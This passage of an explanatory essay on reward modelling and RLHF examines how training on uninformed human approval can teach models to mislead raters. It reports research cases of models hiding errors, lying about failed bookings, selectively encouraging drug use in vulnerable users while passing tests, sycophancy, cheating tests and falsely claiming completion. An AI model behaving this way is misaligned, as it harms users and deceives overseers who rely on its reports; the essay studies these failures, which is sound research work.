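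1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on tasks that she can evaluate by herself.
2. She then trains a more capable agent, A₂, and A₁ helps her evaluate its work.
3. She repeats this, with each agent helping her to evaluate the one after it.

Suppose A₂ writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so A₁ summarises the plot, checks the grammar and reports on how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can use ordinary reward modelling to train A₁ to do them. An assistant might also summarise large amounts of data or interpret the internal workings of the agent being evaluated.

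Of the four papers, this one comes closest to the requirement that approval be informed. An assistant that could explain what happens inside A₂ would give the user some of what A₂ knows. But nobody had a reliable way to produce such explanations, so the proposal includes the informed oversight problem.

Leike and colleagues also compare the scheme to logical formulas. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent looks for a behaviour x that the user's evaluation φ accepts, which corresponds to

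∃x. φ(x)

("there is an x such that φ is true of x"). With one assistant, the formula becomes

∃x ∀y. φ(x, y)

The problem has the form "there is an x such that, for every y, φ is true of x and y". If y is an objection that the assistant might raise, the agent has to find a behaviour x that survives every objection. More assistants add more layers, and the range of problems grows quickly. The comparison assumes that the user evaluates correctly whenever she gets the right assistance. This assumption fails if she sometimes accepts a bad x despite a good objection, because she is then not computing φ.

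The assistants have to cover every aspect of the task. If none of them checks whether the novel copies an existing book, A₂ can copy without penalty. Leike and colleagues suggest training one agent to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what the first has left out.

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes grow from one level to the next. If each agent preserves 95% of the accuracy of the evaluation before it, only about 60% is left after ten levels. The loss could be much smaller if the agents catch one another's errors. The researchers hoped to find a training process that corrects itself in this way, but stressed that the approach was not guaranteed to succeed.

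### Experts, critics and AI graders

Developers now draw on a wider range of ratings than the 2022 contractors gave. ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these clicks to improve its models. The clicks are about as raw as ratings can be, because users give them in a moment and often before acting on the advice. Unlike hired raters, users have the advantage of knowing what they meant to ask. But they also enjoy being agreed with, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on such clicks.

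Expert raters know things that users and ordinary contractors don't. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of how well models handle medical conversations, 262 physicians helped write rubrics, which are lists of specific things that a reply should or shouldn't contain. A language model then marks each reply against the rubric. Developers can also use rubrics to produce rewards during training. An expert may spend an hour on a rubric, which an AI grader can then apply to thousands of attempts at the same question. This restores some of the reflection that was lost when raters spent only a few seconds on each rating. But the expert writes the rubric before seeing those attempts, so a reply that is dangerous in a way she didn't foresee may lose no points.

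A critic model helps a person while she rates. In 2024 OpenAI trained one, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT, and reported that reviewers with its help usually did better than those who worked alone. This is a simple version of what recursive reward modelling calls for, with one assistant and a task where the person can check most of the criticisms herself.

AI graders can also work without a person. They are cheap enough to score every attempt in a training run, and they can reason about each one for as long as the developers will pay for. An AI grader may therefore meet the time condition much better than the contractors did but still lack the relevant knowledge or skill, like the judge in OpenAI's word-count experiment.

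### Written principles

Companies also write down how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to look for the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal meaning, and not to flatter the user. This is close to the target Ouyang and colleagues named in 2022, with more detail about what the user's intentions cover.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, appeals to reflection more directly. It says that when users come to rely on Claude, it matters whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who wants a working program may be happy never to learn how to write it, but someone trying to become a programmer may later wish that Claude had taught her more and done less.

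The constitution's wording about what users would endorse on reflection changes the training signal only if it affects the scores. Anthropic says it can, because Claude uses the constitution to generate training conversations and rank possible responses. Suppose a user shows a model her business plan. She would give a thumbs-up to a reply full of praise. A grader that has to consider what she would endorse on reflection may instead prefer a warning that the rent is too high, and training on its ranking will then favour the warning.

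This resembles the easy case in Christiano's 2014 essay, where a programmer can ask the system for Hugh's considered rating. No such system existed in 2014. A language model can now give a rating, but it is a prediction, and usually nobody does the few hours of thinking that would test it. If the grader wrongly predicts what people come to endorse, training will pass that error on to the model.

The wording helps even less to ensure that approval is informed. Suppose the answering model has worked out that the business plan infringes somebody's patent, and doesn't mention it. A grader that hasn't noticed the infringement will score the reply as though the patent didn't exist, regardless of any principle about reflection. The grader may be able to notice it, particularly if developers built it from the same model, but then its own knowledge makes the approval informed, and the principle only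 gives it a reason to look.

### The case that researchers dropped the condition

On one reading, the people who built reward modelling gave up reflective and informed approval and made the raw rating the target. The best evidence for this reading is their instructions to raters and their training objectives. The 2017 contractors were instructed to ignore everything outside a clip of a second or two. The formulas for training the reward model treat raters' choices as correct apart from random error, and none has a term for what raters would have said with more time or knowledge.

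When a rater couldn't see something that mattered, the researchers sometimes made it visible, as they did with the white lines, and sometimes removed it from the task. They dropped the torque penalty from the robot experiments and the question about potential harm from the InstructGPT project. Each decision made sense for its project, but together they fit a pattern of narrowing the target to what a contractor can judge quickly.

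Ouyang and colleagues' own description also supports this reading. They say that they aligned their models to the preferences of a particular group, and that they did not attempt to capture what people would endorse on reflection. OpenAI sold InstructGPT to customers without requiring that the approval it was trained on be informed, so in practice the company had given up that condition.

The change began in 2015, when Christiano replaced imagined reflection with actual reflection, which takes a rater's time. Once companies were paying for tens of thousands of comparisons, they had a strong reason to make each one short.

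### The case that they postponed it

On the other reading, simple ratings were a first step that scalable oversight was meant to complete. Leike and colleagues published their plan for assisted evaluation only a year after the first experiments. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues described learning from direct human preferences as a step towards methods such as amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. They chose to work on language partly because people and AI systems will need it to explain complicated things to each other. Ouyang and colleagues called RLHF a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems.

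The same people also appear on both sides of the supposed break. Christiano co-wrote the papers from 2017, 2019 and 2022, and Leike co-wrote those from 2017, 2018 and 2022. Both were working on assisted oversight during this period, so they are unlikely to have forgotten about it each time they hired contractors.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* reports that Christiano explained his reasons in 2023, describing RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to "productively work on more challenging alignment problems", such as debate. A team needs to be able to train a model on simple ratings before it can test whether assisted ratings are better.

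He also set out views he says he has held since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible strategy was for people to rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from AI systems, and then to train the model to take highly rated actions. This is recognisably the approval-direction of the earlier essays. He expected simple versions to run into difficulties, and perhaps to be totally unworkable, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system that behaved well in training might later do serious harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

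There is good evidence that the researchers meant to postpone the requirement that approval be informed. Recollections from 2023 would be weak evidence by themselves of what researchers intended in 2017, but they agree with what Leike, Ziegler and their colleagues wrote in 2018 and 2019. The models did not necessarily learn from informed ratings in the meantime, because the raters of 2017, 2019 and 2022 worked without the trained assistants that recursive reward modelling requires, and their raw ratings determined the reward.

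Christiano stands by his work on RLHF but rejects the idea that progress on RLHF automatically counts as progress on alignment. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a method which can't keep up with more capable agents is only a stopgap. By that standard, critic models and expert rubrics count as the next step the plan promised only where they let a rater correctly judge work she would otherwise have got wrong. If developers use them mainly to produce ratings more cheaply and in greater numbers, the requirement that approval be informed is still unmet.

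## Evidence on training against uninformed approval

A model trained on bad ratings might do visibly careless work, as Christiano predicted in 2014, or it might learn to make bad work look good. Several research groups have since trained models on flawed ratings and compared what the raters approved of with what was correct.

### Raters with a few minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied raters who were short of time. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People working without a time limit had already determined the correct answers and written tests for the programs, averaging 34 per problem, so the researchers could check both the raters and the model.

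During training, the researchers used automatic scores in place of human raters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, they observed that people checking a program wrote two or three simple tests for it. They then rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its official tests. This rule agreed with human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another.

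Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
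|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

RLHF hardly changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their work more often. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise.

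The raters put in at least as much effort after training as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the wrong outputs had become harder to fault. Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began in favor of one answer and ended in favor of the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its made-up evidence was more plausible. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests.

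Ten minutes is far longer than the four seconds that a rating took in 2017, but it still wasn't enough. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the raters' skill, so their results can't show how much more time or skill would help. They did test a perfect reward, given only for correct work. Correctness then went up, and people approved far fewer wrong outputs than after ordinary training. No real rater is that reliable, but the result suggests that the problem was the rewards, not RLHF itself.

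### A rerun with the whole story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the reward models in the reading experiment never received the story. They scored each argument about it using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

The model in training saw little more, because the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the question, and about 86–88% did not. When the researchers repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

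They then reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving the whole story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas under the original conditions it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. So access to the whole story accounts for most of the improvement, and the change of model or the added reasoning was enough to stop the decline.

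Wen's team argued that the missing information was realistic, since people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer. Wen also pointed out that judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other help, and that any competent developer would give both models enough information to learn the task.

The dispute changes which condition was missing in the reading experiment. The time limit applied to the people who judged the finished models, but the people whose ratings were used for the task-specific reward model had no time limit. The training reward lacked information, and a reward that can't depend on whether an answer is true can only depend on how it sounds. Yet this isn't quite the informed oversight problem, because in most cases the model didn't know the right answer either. The information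 it had that its overseer lacked was that it was guessing and that its quotations were not in the text it had been given.

The rerun is also the closest thing in this debate to a test of better-informed raters, and its results favour them. But both the raters and the model were given the story, so the rerun can't separate the effect of informing the raters from that of informing the model. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the new model's mistakes.

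Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, so its rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is the better remaining evidence that RLHF can make errors harder to catch. The size of that rise is doubtful, however, because the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the original experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

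### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches when raters think carefully but can't see everything. The rater sees a record of the agent's work, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the work by its expected quality under that belief.

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a program, and the attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with an error message is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. The agent can also suppress the error message, which makes a failure worth −4 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

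The rater sees only the log. If it is blank, she thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried. She therefore rates a blank log at 0.25 × (−4) + 0.75 × 0 = −1.

| Agent's policy | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5 |

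Training on a rater's ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that, compared with the best policy, the agent gets a better rating and makes the rater overestimate its work by more. In this example, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5. This happens even though the rater reasons correctly, and it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive her.

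If the rater became suspicious enough to put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, she would rate a blank log below −2, and the agent would do better by showing its errors. But suspicion can also lead the agent to produce logs the user doesn't want. Suppose a second program always installs successfully and leaves the log blank, which is worth 5 to the user. With detailed logging, the installation is worth only 4 because the user has to scroll through pages of output. If the rater thinks a blank log has a 60% chance of meaning success, she rates it 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the agent gets a higher rating for the detailed log.

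This is overjustification. The agent reduces the rater's average underestimate of its work from 2 to 0, but the work's true value falls from 5 to 4. More trust wouldn't solve the problem. If the rater were 90% sure that a blank log meant success, she would rate it 4.5, and the agent could get that rating by installing nothing.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a worse policy for this reason. Let J be a policy's true average value, J_obs its average rating, E⁺ the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate. Then

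J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Now compare the policy that RLHF prefers with the best one, and write Δ for the difference in each quantity. The preferred policy has a higher rating and a lower true value, so ΔJ_obs is positive and ΔJ is negative. It follows that

ΔE⁺ − ΔE⁻ > 0

Either E⁺ has gone up (deceptive inflation) or E⁻ has gone down (overjustification). In the first example, 0.5 = −1 + 1.5. The theorem assumes that the learner has unlimited ratings and finds the best policy according to them, and that the same events always produce the same record.

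Developers who knew exactly what a rater believed could allow for it when interpreting her ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF went wrong. The agent found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings fit more than one view of what the user wanted, so the agent still hid errors even with a perfect model of the rater. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to write down than a single percentage.

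*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure in a language model trained as a booking assistant. The model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly when told about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter supplied one fact the overseer had lacked, much as the white lines did in the 2017 robot hand case, but the assistant learned another way to avoid a bad rating.

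### Users who can be swayed

The booking assistant exploited something its users couldn't see. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs again. These users could see everything, but some still gave a thumbs-up to harmful replies that encouraged them to give in.

The researchers had a language model play the users and rate the chatbot's responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to produce more of the kinds of responses that got a thumbs-up, then repeated the cycle. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well. Within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, sometimes with practical advice.

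Most people seeking help would presumably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of vulnerable users to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 1 for 2 users in 100 and lowers it by 1 for the other 98. A chatbot that encourages everybody lowers its average rating by 0.96, while one that encourages only the 2 raises it by 0.02. The gain is small, but training rewards it. Someone who read 20 randomly chosen conversations would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

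Published tests of sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing wrong with the trained models. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained models' scores matched those of the original model. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores, so developers who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model reason privately before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, even when it had to misread the user's situation to do so. An overseer who read this reasoning would sometimes see that the model was openly willing to manipulate the user, but would usually see a sincere-sounding excuse. This is a problem for any plan to inform the overseer by showing her the model's reasoning.

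These users were all simulated, and the researchers made the vulnerable ones easy to spot by giving them traits such as gullibility. They report that the exact cue did not matter. They concede that the feedback was unrealistic in some settings, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, though it can still learn what works on raters in general.

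### Agreeing with the user

A model can learn that people like to hear they are right without knowing anything about an individual rater. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing comparisons between replies, raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training against a reward model sometimes made answers more sycophantic and less truthful.

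This suggests that ratings contribute to sycophancy, but the finished assistants had been through several kinds of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models, from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the final release. The paper reports two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training.

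The later training includes both training on preferences and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. If versions with only supervised fine-tuning also give up their answers when users push back, raters' preferences can't be the whole cause, although the example replies may themselves reflect what people like. When the user named an alternative, most of the later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A user who pushes back learns very little from the model's agreement, because she gets it whether or not the model had good grounds for its first answer.

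These studies measure what models do, not how people perceive it. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the research and found five ways of measuring sycophancy, none of which tested human perception. A model that changes its answer when a user objects may be flattering the user or may have treated the objection as evidence. Scores on such tests don't show whether users were well informed or misled.

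### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that praised and agreed with users excessively. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about going hungry, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI withdrew the update the following week.

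In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a second account, published on 2 May, it said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had combined with other changes, including fresher data and changes to memory, to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI offered this as an early assessment, so it doesn't establish how much of the effect came from the clicks.

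OpenAI's checks before release had a related weakness. The company tested the update on a small number of users and measured their clicks, their preferences between replies and how much they used ChatGPT. A model that has learned to win thumbs-ups by flattery will do well on a test that counts thumbs-ups. Testers who tried the model by hand had noticed something wrong, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* faults OpenAI for overriding them. They were better placed than the average user to give informed approval because they knew how earlier versions behaved and had time to compare, but there were few of them and their doubts were harder to quantify.

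This is the only case here that involved a commercial product with many real users. It is also the least controlled, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that removed only the clicks.

### Errors that reviewers miss

OpenAI could see the flattery once users complained about it, but in some work nobody may notice the errors. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make later AI systems safe. Much of this research has no clear test of success, and people judge it unreliably. They argue that training on human approval would leave errors concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

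This could happen without any deception. Suppose an agent's reports contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Suppose also that training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

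The reports have improved, since reviewers now miss 17 errors instead of 26, but the share of errors they catch has dropped from 74% to about 35%. If reviewers judge quality by the errors they find, the reports will seem about eight times better, even though the number of missed errors has fallen by only a third. Reviewers may then become overconfident. This risk is greater if training also turns obvious errors into subtle ones, because the number of missed errors can then rise.

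Bowkis and colleagues argue for this claim but do not test it. They cite developers' reports on their own recent models as evidence that errors of this general kind exist. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that capable models sometimes hide failure, but not that reviewers miss it, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues is more direct evidence, since people missed more of the errors after the models were trained, but its problems were short and its models small.

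### Did the failures happen gracefully?

Christiano had predicted lackadaisical work that people would soon notice. The reading model's work was lackadaisical, since it always answered with the same letter, but it wrote a persuasive argument for each answer, so a rater who saw one answer at a time couldn't notice the pattern. Researchers can miss such a pattern too. The model that Wen and colleagues had released as the starting point for RLHF already chose B in 88.5% of cases, which they didn't know until Chandna and colleagues looked.

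The chatbot therapist picked out the users who would reward encouragement and actively urged them on, so its behavior was not "lackadaisical." Training had taught it to serve a distorted version of what those users wanted, which is what Christiano expected from an agent with a badly specified goal.

The GPT-4o update fits the prediction best. Users noticed its flattery within days because it was blatant and reached everyone. Customers in the RLHS shopping experiment, by contrast, rated a misleading chatbot as highly as an honest one until they learned what they had bought. People quickly notice failures that are visible in the reply itself, but they are much less reliable at noticing failures that depend on hidden facts or affect only a few users.

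Christiano's exception for overseers who deliberately approve of concealment is too narrow. Lang's rater gives a blank log a decent rating because she can't tell what it means, and that is enough to teach the agent to hide errors. A superficial overseer will often make similar mistakes, so the prediction covers far fewer cases than Christiano intended.

He also expected an agent with a bad goal to resist correction, and the evidence neither supports nor undermines his contrast. Models trained with better rewards behaved better in the experiments by Wen and by Chandna, but those were fresh training runs. They don't show whether a model that had already learned to mislead people would stop if it were then trained with better ratings. OpenAI's case doesn't show this either, because OpenAI solved its problem by going back to an older model.

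The experiments test Christiano's design only indirectly. Researchers trained the models on raw ratings or imitations of them, and the ratings covered finished replies, not each step of the agent's reasoning. Most of the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, though Williams and colleagues found the same behaviour in one with 27 billion.

It isn't clear whether larger models would do better or worse. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to produce more effective manipulation. The rerun of the reading experiment gives some reason for hope. Once a newer model had the whole story, correct answers were a good way to earn approval, and it learned to give them. A more capable model will be able to earn approval this way on more tasks. On tasks it still can't do, honest work will earn little approval, so it can still gain by bluffing, and it may bluff better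 than a weaker model would.
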